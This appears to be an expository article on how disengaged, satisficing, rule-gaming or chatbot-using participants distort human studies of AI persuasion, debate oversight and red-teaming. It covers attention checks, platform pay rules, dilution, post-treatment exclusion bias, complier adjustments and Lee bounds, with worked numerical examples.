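# Ensuring participants genuinely engage in human studies of AI persuasion and oversight

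## What it means for a study participant to be engaged

Participant engagement is the extent to which a person in a study reads the material, thinks about it and tries to do what the task asks. Research on AI persuasion and on human oversight of AI depends on engagement, because much of that research pays strangers on the internet to stand in for voters, customers or supervisors. For example, a study might pay a fixed fee for judging a debate between two AI systems on a chemistry question, with a transcript of several thousand words. One judge scrolls to the bottom, picks the first debater's answer and submits it. The answer is wrong, and the researchers record that a human overseer failed to tell a sound argument from an unsound one. But this judge was a disengaged participant, so the error is no evidence of what a judge who reads the debate can do. If the guess had been right, as about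 half of guesses between two answers are, the researchers would have recorded a success with equally little evidence.

### What the studies ask of people

Persuasion experiments usually measure a participant's attitude, present an argument, and measure the attitude again. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of six turns and 14 minutes. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, so a participant talking to the AI had roughly 1,750 words to read in a typical session. Participants could end the conversation after the second turn. One who made little effort might send two one-word messages, read none of the replies, and repeat their first rating.

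In a debate study, AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides which answer is right. Researchers study debate as a method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges answered 41.3% of questions correctly before a debate and 57.6% after it. The questions were about scientific and technological discoveries that take specialist knowledge to assess. Judges can improve in this way only by following the arguments. A judge who doesn't follow them will keep the earlier answer or rely on a surface cue, such as which debater wrote more.

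Red-teaming is the deliberate probing of an AI system to find harmful or faulty behaviour. It involves less reading than other study tasks, but participants must work to think of new attacks and keep trying after a refusal. A disengaged participant pastes in an attack from an internet forum, gives up at the first refusal, or reports a mildly rude reply as a discovery. If enough participants stop early, faults go undetected and the system looks safer than it is.

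### Five different problems

Researchers often use "inattentive" for people who are doing quite different things. *Learning to Pay Attention* (Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis, 2026) tested ways of detecting inattentive respondents on nine survey datasets. One came from a survey of 14,765 American high-school students, known for its "mischievous" respondents, teenagers who deliberately gave extreme or implausible answers. A teenager who makes up a shocking answer has usually read the question, while someone who clicks through at random may not have.

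Inattention in the narrow sense means failing to take in the question or the material, whether because of fatigue, a second browser tab or haste. Shorter texts, clearer layout, and checks that make people go back and read reduce it.

Satisficing means giving an answer that is just good enough to finish, with less effort than a considered answer needs. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s to describe how people who lack the time or mental capacity to compare every option take the first one that meets a standard they have set. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the idea to surveys. He argued that answering well takes four steps, which are working out what the question means, searching memory, forming a judgement from what comes up, and fitting that judgement to the answer options. Weak satisficers go through all four steps carelessly, while strong satisficers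 skip the search and the judgement and give an answer that looks reasonable, such as "don't know" or the same rating for every item. Krosnick expected more satisficing when the task is hard and when the person has less ability or motivation. Judging a technical debate outside one's own field is hard, so the theory predicts a fair amount of satisficing even among honest judges. *Failed attention checks*, a help page from the recruitment company Prolific, similarly notes that real people look for shortcuts and may skip whatever seems unnecessary to read. Attention checks do little about satisficing, since a satisficer may have read every word. Making the task easier or rewarding accuracy is more likely to reduce it.

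Some participants, by contrast, pay close attention to the rules but engage in rule-gaming, which means technically satisfying the payment or scoring rules while defeating their purpose. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, describes respondents who alternate between "Agree" and "Strongly agree" because a long run of identical answers might get them caught. MTurk is Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and workers there typically prove that they finished a survey by entering a code. Agley, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Quality control questions on Amazon’s Mechanical Turk (MTurk)*, note that a few workers invent a code; in their survey, nine of the first 1,100 claims did not qualify for payment. Asking such people to read more carefully won't help, so the researcher has to change what the study pays for or verify it better.

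Participants answer insincerely when they understand the question but give an answer they do not believe. They may do so out of mischief, for money (claiming to be a hiring manager because the study wants hiring managers), or out of politeness, as when a persuadee reports a change of mind that the researcher seems to hope for. Longer reading times would not help. Agley and colleagues repeat two suggestions from earlier work, which are to keep the eligibility criteria out of the advertisement and to ask about something that cannot be true. Their own example was whether the participant had recently travelled to, or done business with, Latveria, a country that exists only in Marvel comics.

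The newest problem is delegation to AI, where a participant uses a chatbot to produce part or all of an answer. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, count a survey response as AI-assisted if the participant wrote at least one open-ended answer with a chatbot's help. They group people who only wanted their grammar corrected with people who handed over the whole question, because researchers cannot tell them apart. Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack* also distinguishes a real person using a chatbot from an autonomous agent that completes the survey with no human involved. Identity checks can help against agents, but not against chatbot use by people who are who they claim to be. Chatbots also pass ordinary attention checks, so researchers have to ask participants not to use them, monitor how text is entered, or both.

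One participant can show several of these problems in a single session. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67.4% of suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of everyone else, even though every chatbot the researchers tried got it right. The researchers guess that some people had AI do the writing and clicked through the rest without reading.

### Checks and engagement metrics

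An attention check is an item whose answer shows whether the participant read the instructions or material. The most common type is the instructed-response item, such as Kay's "Choose strongly disagree for this item". Agley and colleagues made theirs less obvious by asking how hard participants had worked at school, then telling them to ignore the question and select the last option. Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* also permits nonsensical statements, such as that the participant swims across the Atlantic to get to work, as long as nobody could reasonably agree with them. In a study of five minutes or more, a researcher may refuse payment for failed attention checks only if the participant fails at least two.

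Comprehension checks test whether participants understand the task. A debate study might ask whether both debaters are free to lie. Prolific asks researchers to put such questions at the start, keep the instructions in view, and allow at least two attempts. Recall checks come after the material and ask what was in it. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a study of how people treat an AI's verdicts, describes a closing question with six options about how accurate the AI model was. This question led to the exclusion of 52 of 493 recruits, though someone guessing at random would pass one time in six. The same study told participants to set two sliders to −20 and 33, and the researchers accepted answers up to two points off after some people complained that the slider moved on submission. Prolific does not let researchers refuse payment over a check that relies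 on memory, but they can still exclude the person from the analysis.

Researchers can use reversed item pairs to detect careless answers without a trick question. Kay gave participants 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk", scattered through a personality survey. Someone who agrees with both is probably not reading. Across a sample, answers to the two statements in a pair should correlate negatively, and a positive correlation means that careless answers have outweighed the real ones.

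Researchers can detect straight-lining, or giving the same response to item after item, without adding a special question. They disagree about how long a run of identical answers has to be to count. Kay set the threshold at more than half the survey in a row, while the study of AI verdicts dropped one participant for a run of four and another for a run of eight. A sensible limit depends on the questions, since a person with steady views may honestly agree with four similar statements.

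Cutoffs for answering too quickly vary just as much. Kay flagged anyone who averaged under two seconds per item. In a study of bogus survey respondents, Pew Research Center set the cutoff at three minutes for a survey with a median time of seven, and 87% of the bogus respondents passed. Other researchers make participants wait before they can answer. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges had to wait ten seconds before choosing which of two documents a human had written. Reading the 150-word previews of both documents takes about 75 seconds at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute, so a ten-second wait stops automatic clicking but doesn't prevent skimming.

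Written answers give researchers more evidence of engagement. A screener is a test that people must pass before researchers assign them to a condition. A writing screener asks for a sentence or two, and a person or a language model judges whether the reply shows any effort. Graders can use Xu and Malkin's standard for low-quality replies, which covers answering "yes" or "no" to an open question, or writing something unrelated, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to evaluate their engagement screener and excluded the persuadees who failed. Answers to open questions can also suggest that a participant is using a chatbot. When asked for the shape of a red ball, most people in Xu and Malkin's survey wrote "round" or "circle", while suspected chatbot users tended to write "sphere", sometimes in a full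 sentence.

Researchers running persuasion and red-teaming studies can also use the conversation log to compute engagement metrics, which are behavioural measures of effort such as the number of messages, the words per message or the time between messages. Unlike a check, a metric has no natural pass mark. Hackenburg and colleagues built limits into the chat software: a minimum of two turns, a maximum of ten, and an automatic end if either side was inactive for four minutes. Engagement metrics can also miss engagement, because a persuadee can read every word and type very little.

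Keystroke records show how text got into the answer box. Nearly a third of the responses that Xu and Malkin analysed contained at least one copy or paste, so a single instance is weak evidence that a participant used a chatbot. They flagged participants who both copied text from the survey and pasted in text from outside it, counting only passages of ten words or more. They also flagged anyone who pasted at least once for every open-ended question, which catches people who show the chatbot a screenshot instead of copying the text. One participant pasted an answer that still contained "Ask ChatGPT", a button label from the chatbot's page, then deleted those words before submitting. The rules miss anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer. Hackenburg and colleagues instead disabled copy and paste for everyone.

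### How the platforms recruit, rate and pay

Most participants in these examples came from online platforms, whose rules affect how much participants gain by making an effort. Prolific limits who can join. By its own figures, it invites 13% of the applicants on its waiting list and 55% of those pass onboarding, so about 7% of applicants get in. New participants show an identity document and take a live video selfie. After that, each participant has a quality score that changes with researchers' approvals, rejections and reports, and Prolific permanently removes people who collect too many rejections.

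MTurk began as a general labour market and has a looser structure. As Agley and colleagues described in 2021, a "requester" posts a task with a price, Amazon lists it for all qualified workers, and the requester approves the finished work. The workers are anonymous to the requester, who must rely on their track records. When Xu and Malkin recruited in 2025, they admitted only American workers with at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%.

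CloudResearch, a company that also sells tools for recruiting on MTurk, opened its own platform, Connect, in 2022. Participants must be adults in the United States. They find Connect through advertisements, friends, message boards and YouTube videos, and the company tests them for fraud and inattention when they sign up. CloudResearch's *Contribute, earn, and be part of our community!*, a page for participants, compares the platform's quality score, which goes up to 850, to a credit score and says that a high score gives participants priority for new projects.

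These ratings give people a reason to avoid rejection, which takes less effort than thinking hard. Pay has a similar effect, because all three platforms pay for a completed task. Hourly figures, such as Prolific's minimum of £6 or $8 and the $7.50 that Connect adopted according to CloudResearch's *Connect Keeps Getting Better! Learn about New Updates* (2024), are used to set the price of the task. Prolific tells researchers that the base reward stays the same however long a participant takes. Suppose a debate study pays $4 for an expected 20 minutes, or $12 an hour. A judge who reads everything and takes half an hour earns $8 an hour, while one who skims and finishes in five minutes earns $48 an hour. Researchers can add a bonus for correct answers, but on Prolific the base reward alone has to meet the minimum.

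The penalties for rushing are mild. Prolific's *Who should I reject?* allows rejection for speed only when someone's total time is three standard deviations below the mean. If judges take 20 minutes on average with a standard deviation of seven, the cutoff is minus one minute, so no one can be rejected for speed. Researchers also may not reject someone for spending too little time on a particular page, even if that page holds the whole debate. They can drop the judge's answer from the analysis, but they still have to pay for it.

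Skimming can also hide underpayment. According to Prolific's *Underpaying studies*, the company calculates a study's real hourly rate from participants' median completion time. If most judges in the $4 study finish in five minutes, the study appears to pay $48 an hour, but a careful judge who needs 40 minutes earns $6 an hour, which is below Prolific's minimum.

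## How disengaged participants distort results

### Dilution

If researchers keep everyone's answers, their results average over people who did the task and people who didn't. Suppose that a share d of participants are disengaged and would give the same answers in any condition, while the material shifts everyone else's answers by an average of T. Across the whole sample,

observed effect = (1 − d) × T + d × 0 = (1 − d) × T.

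If a conversation with an AI moves engaged people by 10 points on a 100-point attitude scale, and 20% of participants ignore it, the researchers will measure an effect of 8 points. Statisticians call this attenuation, or dilution. The sample a study needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so the researchers need about 1.56 times as many participants (1/0.8²) to have the same chance of detecting it.

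Judges who guess between two options still get half of the answers right, so if engaged judges have an accuracy of a,

observed accuracy = (1 − d) × a + 0.5 × d.

If engaged judges answer correctly 88% of the time and 20% of judges guess, the group scores 80.4%. Guessing pulls scores towards 50%, so it raises scores that would otherwise be lower than that. If a skilful dishonest debater misleads engaged judges so often that only 40% of them answer correctly, the same share of guessers raises the group's score to 42%, and the debater looks slightly less dangerous.

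Researchers can solve this formula for a only if they know d. An observed score of 80.4% implies an accuracy of 83.8% if 10% of judges were guessing, and 93.4% if 30% were. Attention checks give only a rough estimate of d, because some skimmers pass them and some careful readers fail them.

Ahler, Roush and Sood, in *The micro-task market for lemons* (2021), measured how much bad responses diluted the effect in an experiment they ran on MTurk in June 2020. Respondents read that American unemployment had fallen from 5.0% to 4.8% in 2016 and that inflation had fallen from 2.1% to 1.9%. Half read that this happened when Barack Obama was president, and the other half that it happened when Republicans controlled Congress. Partisans tend to think better of an economic change when their own side is in charge. Among respondents who raised no suspicion, the own-party version improved ratings of the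 unemployment figure by 12.5 percentage points and of the inflation figure by 9.1. Among suspicious respondents, the effect was 5.3 points for unemployment and indistinguishable from zero for inflation. Averaged over the two questions, the effect was 28% smaller in the full sample than among the unsuspicious respondents.

The researchers had flagged about 38% of the sample, either for an IP address that was foreign, duplicated or blacklisted, or for claiming at least two unlikely things, such as having an artificial limb and belonging to a gang. Some of these people may have read every word, so the 28% cut reflects bad data in general, not just inattention. If all of them had ignored the party cue, the dilution formula would predict a 38% cut. The actual cut was smaller because they did respond to the unemployment question, though weakly. In a 2018 experiment, Ahler and colleagues flagged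 about 25% of respondents, and the cut was 10.1%. There is no standard correction that readers can apply to other studies.

### Errors that look like findings

Both formulas assume that disengaged answers have no pattern. Ahler and colleagues warn that people who answer for fun may react to a treatment in a distinctive way, which would bias the result instead of shrinking it. Laziness can also bias the result if it leads people to a particular answer.

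In a study where an AI recommends answers, the easiest thing for a participant to do is accept them. Suppose engaged judges are right 75% of the time when the AI is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. If 20% of judges are disengaged and accept every recommendation, accuracy rises to 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 100% = 80% when the AI is right and falls to 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 0% = 48% when it is wrong. The gap between the two, a natural measure of over-reliance, grows from 15 points to 32. The researchers might conclude that people trust the AI too much and recommend warnings or better explanations, but these won't help judges who don't read them.

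Overall accuracy can hide disengagement. If the AI in this example is right on 80% of questions and engaged judges average 72%, the whole group, including disengaged judges, averages 73.6%. Disengagement raises the average because the AI alone is more accurate than the engaged judges.

Disengagement can also create a difference between two conditions that are equally good. Suppose judges who read the material are 80% accurate whether they see a debate or a consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one assigned answer. The debate transcripts are longer, so 30% of judges give up and guess in the debate arm, compared with 10% in the consultancy arm. If guesses are right half the time, observed accuracy is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71% for debate and 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77% for consultancy, a false gap of 6 points. The same imbalance can hide a real benefit. If debate raised the accuracy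 of engaged judges to 86%, the debate arm would score 75.2%, still below the consultancy arm's 77%.

Random answers do the most damage when researchers want to know how common a rare attitude is. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues, 2022) examined a survey question about how justified respondents felt it was for their own party to use violence to pursue its goals. The five options ran from "Not at all" to "A great deal", and earlier researchers had counted the top four as support. Someone who picks at random therefore has an 80% chance of appearing to support violence. In the paper's first experiment, 31% of respondents failed a test of engagement. If that many people answered at random and nobody supported violence, the survey would still report support of 0.31 × 0.8 = 24.8%.

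Westwood and colleagues had respondents read a news story about an attack, name the state where it happened, and say whether the attacker was justified. They treated anyone who got the state wrong as disengaged. When the story was about a driver who attacked members of the other party, 38% of disengaged respondents and 12% of engaged ones said the driver was justified. For a politically motivated murder, the figures were 34% and 4%, and a repeat with a different survey company gave 28% and 6%. The median published estimate of support for political violence was 18.5%, while the median in the new experiments was 2.9%. Disengagement explains only part of that difference, because the new questions also described a specific crime instead of leaving respondents to decide what "violence" meant.

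Random answers usually weaken correlations, but they can strengthen them when the same people answer several questions carelessly. Westwood and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which engaged people with some trait are 10 percentage points more likely to support violence than engaged people without it. Another group, 20% of the sample, is disengaged. Of these people, 80% report the trait and 80% report supporting violence, with no connection between the two answers. In the combined data, people with the trait appear 21.7 points more likely to support violence. In the researchers' real data, respondents with the most aggressive personalities were 82 points more likely to support violence than those with the least aggressive. The difference fell to 67 points when the researchers dropped disengaged respondents, and to 20 when they also used a more specific question.

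The political scientists Kalmoe and Mason, who designed the original question, objected to the engagement test in *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence* (2022). They agree that researchers should discard people who are truly inattentive, but point out that the state was a trivial detail in a 100-word passage, and that aggressive people may be more likely both to miss such details and to sincerely approve of violence. If so, dropping everyone who failed the test would remove some real supporters. In the repeat of the murder experiment, 19% of respondents failed. Without assumptions about what those people really think, the share who believe the murder was justified could be anywhere from 4.7% to 23.7%. Westwood and colleagues put the ceiling for support at 6.86%, under assumptions they describe as generous.

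Researchers still disagree about how many Americans support political violence. According to *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, 35.6% of a national panel thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims. Someone who answers 20 such questions at random will almost certainly endorse at least one, though that doesn't show how many of the panel answered at random. IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025) describes a survey that used AI to probe people's answers and found far less support than recent polls had.

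### Excluding participants after assignment

Dropping disengaged participants before analysing the data can itself distort the results if researchers exclude them for something they did after being assigned to a condition. This is called post-treatment exclusion. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in every respect, including traits that nobody measured. But if the condition affects who passes an engagement test, the people who remain in one group may differ from those who remain in the other. In three of the political-violence experiments, the test was about the same story that the researchers were varying, so the condition could have affected who passed.

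Suppose a persuasion study recruits equal numbers of keen and indifferent people. Keen people start at 60 on a 100-point scale of support for a policy, and talking to an AI about it raises their support by 12 points. Indifferent people start at 40 and gain 2. With everyone included, the treated group ends at 57, the average of 72 and 42, while the control group stays at 50, so the researchers would correctly measure an average effect of 7 points. Now suppose they drop everyone who fails a question about what the AI said. In the treated group, only keen people pass. In the control group, which chatted with the AI about something easy, everyone passes the equivalent question. The researchers then compare 72 with 50 and estimate an effect of 22 points.

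Of those 22 points, 12 are the real effect on keen people. The other 10 arise because keen people start 20 points higher and make up all of the treated group but only half of the control group. Subtracting each person's starting score would remove those 10 points, provided that keen and indifferent people would have changed by the same amount without the conversation. The remaining estimate of 12 would be correct for keen people but too high for the whole sample. Losing participants' data can also reverse the result. If a software fault lost the data of treated participants who wrote long messages, and these were the keen people, the remaining treated participants would average 42, compared with 50 in the control group. A conversation that raised everyone's support would then seem to lower it by 8 points.

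Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show algebraically that selecting participants on something the treatment affected can bias results in either direction and by any amount. In the simplest case, where the treatment has the same effect on everyone, the bias equals the influence of an unmeasured trait on the outcome, multiplied by the difference in that trait between the remaining participants in each group. Because the trait is unmeasured, researchers know neither quantity. They also reviewed 75 articles reporting experiments in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, and found that 46.7% had adjusted for or selected on something the treatment might have affected. About one in four had dropped participants on that basis.

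They also ran an experiment to show how large the distortion can be. On MTurk, 1,234 people read a short biography of a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court. For half of them, the biography added that Donald Trump had named the judge as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Most of the participants were Democrats, and the extra sentence lowered support for keeping the judge in office by 0.214 on a four-point scale. But among people who placed themselves within one point of the judge on a seven-point ideology scale, the same sentence appeared to raise support by 0.257. Participants had rated the judge's ideology after reading the biography, and the mention of Trump made the judge seem more conservative. The people who felt close to the judge were therefore mostly moderates in the control group and more conservative people in the treated group. Both effects were statistically significant,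 so a researcher who looked only at the subgroup would have had no sign that its result was misleading.

Researchers sometimes defend exclusions by showing that about the same proportion of people failed the check in each condition. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) prove in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* that this isn't enough. Adapted to a study of judges, their counterexample has three equally large groups, none of which is affected by the format they see. The first group always answers correctly but fails the check in the consultancy arm. The other two always answer wrongly, and one of them fails the check in the debate arm. Excluding judges who fail removes a third of each arm. None of the remaining judges in the consultancy arm answer correctly, while half of those in the debate arm do, so debate appears to improve accuracy by 50 percentage points.

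The same problem appeared in real data when Aronow and colleagues repeated a survey experiment on nuclear weapons with 2,733 people from MTurk. Participants read that a nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory had a 90% chance of success, and that a conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, depending on the condition. They then answered a question about how the two weapons compared. Similar shares of people failed this question in the 90% and 45% conditions (6.4% and 7.5%), but women made up 24.9% of those who failed in one condition and 63.7% in the other.

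Some people who failed the check had also paid attention. The original researchers counted "moderate" as the correct description of the drop from 90% to 70%, so participants who considered it large failed. When Aronow and colleagues kept these people in, approval of a nuclear strike was practically the same in the 70% and 45% conditions. The original researchers had argued that Americans have no strong taboo against using nuclear weapons, and the full data supported that claim better than the trimmed data. A check can therefore remove people because of how the material affected them, even when the experiment is meant to study that effect. Any closing question carries this risk, including the one in the study of AI verdicts.

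### Remedies and what they assume

The simplest remedy is to screen participants before assigning them to conditions, so that the condition can't affect who passes and the remaining groups are still comparable. The result then applies only to people who pass the screener, so a study that keeps the most careful half of its recruits provides little evidence about the other half. Screening also can't identify someone who starts out attentive but gives up halfway through a long debate.

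Asking questions before a treatment can prime participants, meaning it changes how they react to the treatment, as Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) explain in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. For example, someone who has just answered questions about party loyalty may read a policy argument in a more partisan way. Blackwell and colleagues cite evidence that some priming effects last for weeks, so putting a few unrelated questions in between may not prevent them. A screener about an unrelated topic is less likely to prime participants than one about the subject of the experiment, though it might still make them read more carefully.

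A researcher can also keep everyone and report the intention-to-treat estimate, which is the difference in outcomes between conditions, counting everyone assigned to each, engaged or not. In the example of the keen and indifferent people, it gives the correct answer of 7. It requires random assignment and an outcome for every participant, which rules out studies where many people leave early. Aronow and colleagues recommend it as the main result. But it includes all the dilution and doesn't correct for unequal disengagement. In the example where 30% of debate judges and 10% of consultancy judges guess, it gives the false gap of 6 points. That figure correctly describes what happens when these participants get these transcripts for this payment, but not how debate affects a judge who reads it.

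To estimate the effect on people who did engage, researchers can divide:

complier effect = intention-to-treat estimate ÷ share who complied.

A complier is someone who takes part in the conversation or reads the material if assigned to it. In this section's first example, 20% of participants ignored the AI and the researchers measured an effect of 8 points. Dividing 8 by 0.8, the share who engaged, gives the conversation's 10-point effect on those participants. Economists usually make this correction with instrumental variables, a method that uses the random assignment to isolate the part of engagement unrelated to people's own traits.

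This correction assumes that the material had no effect on people who did not comply. Aronow and colleagues doubt that this holds for attention checks, because someone can fail a question about a text and still have absorbed some of it. In the keen and indifferent example, half of the people complied, so the correction gives 7 ÷ 0.5 = 14 points, but the true effect on keen people is 12. The extra 2 points come from the small gain among the indifferent. The correction also requires an accurate count of compliers. If a lenient check passes 90% of participants when only 80% were engaged, the first example gives 8 ÷ 0.9 = 8.9 points instead of 10. The method works best when the control group gets no version of the treatment. In a comparison of debate with consultancy, judges can disengage in either arm, and if they do so at different rates, dividing by a single compliance rate will not remove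 the false difference between the arms.

Participants who leave before giving an outcome are a harder problem, because the intention-to-treat estimate requires outcome data they never provided. When more of them leave one condition than another, which is called differential attrition, comparing only the people who finished has the same flaw as post-treatment exclusion. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) presents a widely applicable solution, developed to study whether Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, raised wages. Only people with jobs have wages, and the programme affected who had a job. Lee's method gives the lowest and highest effects consistent with the data, rather than a single estimate.

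Suppose a study assigns 1,000 judges to a short debate format and 1,000 to a long one. The short format keeps 95% of its judges, of whom 760 out of 950 (80%) answer correctly. The long format keeps 90%, of whom 675 out of 900 (75%) answer correctly. A simple comparison gives the short format an advantage of 5 points. But the short-format arm contains about 50 people who would have left if they had been given the long format, and they have no counterparts in the other arm. They make up this share of the fuller arm:

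(95% − 90%) ÷ 95% = 5.3%.

Nobody can tell which 50 judges these are, so the researchers try both extremes. Removing them leaves 710 correct out of 900 (78.9%) if all 50 answered correctly, and 760 out of 900 (84.4%) if all 50 answered wrongly. The advantage of the short format therefore lies between 3.9 and 9.4 points. With an attitude scale, the researchers would calculate the effect twice, once without the highest 5.3% of scores in the fuller arm and once without the lowest 5.3%.

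Lee bounds describe only the people who would finish the study in either condition. They also assume monotonicity, which here means that the long format may make some judges quit, but no judge who would quit the short format would finish the long one. Lee notes that researchers can't fully test this assumption. It fails if the long format makes some people quit from boredom and the short one makes others quit from frustration. Under monotonicity, Lee can say that equal attrition leaves no bias. Aronow and colleagues say that equal failure rates prove nothing, but their counterexample violates monotonicity because each format makes a different group of judges fail. Comparing the backgrounds of the people who remain in each arm can expose this problem, but similar backgrounds don't rule it out.

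Aronow and colleagues offer bounds that don't require monotonicity. In the debate example, the 950 judges who finished the short format might include as many as 100 who would have left the long one, and the 900 who finished the long format might include 50 who would have left the short one. The researchers therefore have to trim both arms, and the short format's advantage could be anywhere from −1.8 to 15.9 points. Montgomery and colleagues list another remedy, filling in every missing answer with the best and then the worst possible value. These extreme-value bounds apply to everyone assigned to either format.

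| Method | Whom the result describes | What it assumes about dropouts | Advantage of the short format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | Judges who finished | The two arms lost similar people | 5.0 points |
| Lee bounds | Judges who would finish either format | The long format only drives people away | 3.9 to 9.4 points |
| Bounds without monotonicity | Judges who would finish either format | Nothing | −1.8 to 15.9 points |
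| Extreme-value bounds | Everyone assigned | Nothing | −1.5 to 13.5 points |

These ranges don't include ordinary sampling error, which would widen them. Only Lee bounds show that the short format is better, and that result depends on an assumption about how people behave.

The width of Lee bounds depends on the difference in attrition between the arms, not on total attrition. Ninety weeks into the Job Corps study, wages were missing for about 54% of people, but Lee still estimated that the programme had raised wages by between 4.2% and 4.3%, because nearly equal shares of both groups had jobs. In a study of judges, losing 20% of participants from each arm can therefore widen Lee bounds less than losing 5% from one arm and 10% from the other. Extreme-value bounds depend on total attrition, and four years into the Job Corps study, with more than 40% of people out of work, they ran from −75%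 to 80%. Researchers can narrow these bounds by collecting missing outcomes. Montgomery and colleagues suggest doing this for some of the people who left, which in a debate study might mean paying a random sample of dropouts extra to come back and judge.

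## Experiments that test attention checks and compare participant pools

Screening people before assignment and adjusting an effect for compliance both depend on telling engaged participants from disengaged ones. Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis point out that survey data don't record who answered carelessly, so researchers can't directly check whether an attention check classifies people correctly. They have to test whether people who pass behave more like attentive people than those who fail.

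### How researchers validate a check

Researchers usually test an attention check with an effect that earlier experiments have established. In one famous problem, people choose between two programmes against a disease that will otherwise kill 600 people. One programme has a certain outcome and the other is a gamble. Most people prefer the certain outcome when the results are described as lives saved, and the gamble when the same results are described as deaths. Someone who hasn't read the description can't react to its wording, so the effect should be larger among people who pass a good check than among those who fail it.

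Suppose the wording shifts attentive people's choices by 40 points, and 90% of those who pass a check are attentive, compared with 30% of those who fail. The dilution formula then gives an effect of 36 points among those who pass and 12 points among those who fail. If the check were unrelated to attention, the effect would be the same in both groups.

Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2014), in *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers*, showed that questions with hidden instructions can reveal inattentive respondents and reduce noise in the results. They also found that a single question isn't the most effective way to improve the data, and recommended using several.

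Kane, Velez and Barabas (2023), in *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias*, developed a check for selecting participants without the bias of post-treatment exclusion. Before random assignment, all participants read the same mock vignette, a short text that resembles the material in the experiment, on a subject such as the publication of federally funded research. They then answer factual questions about it on a new screen, without being able to return to the text. Most of the vignettes had three questions with five or six options each, so someone guessing at random would get all three right less than 1% of the time.

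In five studies with samples from four sources, Kane and colleagues placed mock vignettes, followed by factual questions about them, before published experiments. One of the experiments tested whether criticism of student loan forgiveness lowers support for it. Across the studies, the treatments had larger effects on people who did well on the factual questions. Performance on these questions also predicted how long people spent on later screens and whether they remembered the experimental material. Because a vignette might prime participants, the researchers had a random quarter of participants in two samples skip it, and found no sign that reading it changed the overall effects.

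A weakness of this kind of validation is that attentiveness is not randomly assigned. People who pass may also read better or know more about politics, and those traits could partly explain the larger effect among them. Researchers who use a mock vignette can at least report the effect at each level of attention alongside the intention-to-treat estimate, to show how much the result depends on who counts as attentive.

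### Placement, format and warnings

Small design choices, such as where an attention check appears, can change how many people pass it. YouGov, a polling company, told respondents to select both "very interested" and "not at all interested" when answering a question about their interest in politics. Some people saw this check about 30 seconds into the survey and others after about five and a half minutes, in a survey that typically took eight minutes. People who saw the check later were about 7 percentage points more likely to pass, although the company had expected attention to fade.

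Removing a line break between the instruction and the question also raised the pass rate by about 7 points. Most respondents (61%) used mobile devices, and the change mainly helped people with small screens, who may not have been able to see the whole question at once. Two debate studies could therefore report pass rates of 85% and 92% even if their judges were equally attentive.

Researchers can also try to make participants more careful, for example by warning them that someone will check their answers. Clifford and Jerit (2015) concluded that warnings can increase attention, but found some evidence that they also lead certain people to give more socially desirable answers. In a persuasion study, this could lead more participants to say they changed their minds when they hadn't.

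In a later experiment, 812 MTurk workers filled in a 300-item personality questionnaire. One group first read a warning that careless answers could cost them their payment, another had to type the warning into a box, and a control group saw no warning. Reading the warning improved none of the nine measures of carelessness the researchers compared. Typing it made answers somewhat more consistent, but had no clear effect on attention checks or on the time people spent on each page.

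Even the gain in consistency may be due to differential attrition. Typing the warning took a median of more than three minutes, and many people quit when they saw the task. Only 229 people finished in that group, compared with 294 in the group that just read the warning, and those who stayed may have been more careful from the start.

Blatte and Schaffner (2026), in *Surviving the screens*, looked for respondents who supported two opposite policies in the Cooperative Election Study, a large American academic survey that YouGov runs. For example, some supported both always allowing abortion as a matter of choice and making it illegal in all circumstances, or both having 10% more police on the street and having 10% fewer. YouGov had already removed people who rushed, skipped too many questions, straight-lined too often or wrote nonsense, but 4% to 6% of those who remained gave contradictory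 answers, depending on the year. Pointing out the contradictions to respondents did not make them more attentive during the rest of the survey.

The true share of inattentive respondents may well be higher than the share who contradict themselves. Someone who chooses between "support" and "oppose" at random will support both of two contradictory policies only a quarter of the time, so if 6% of people contradict themselves, 24% could be answering at random. If inattentive people instead give one answer to everything, and half of them choose "support", then 12% would be inattentive. But some contradictions may be slips by people who were mostly paying attention. Only about 2% of respondents contradicted themselves on both abortion and policing.

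### Pew's comparison of three removal methods

Ordinary attention checks are particularly weak against bogus respondents, who make no effort to answer truthfully and only want the reward. In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020) looked for such people in earlier Pew surveys. Of those they found, 84% had passed traditional attention checks, according to Blatte and Schaffner.

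Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three alternative methods for Pew. The survey reached 11,114 American adults through an online marketplace in November 2024, just after the presidential election. Mercer let everyone finish, then calculated what the results would have been if each method had been used to screen respondents.

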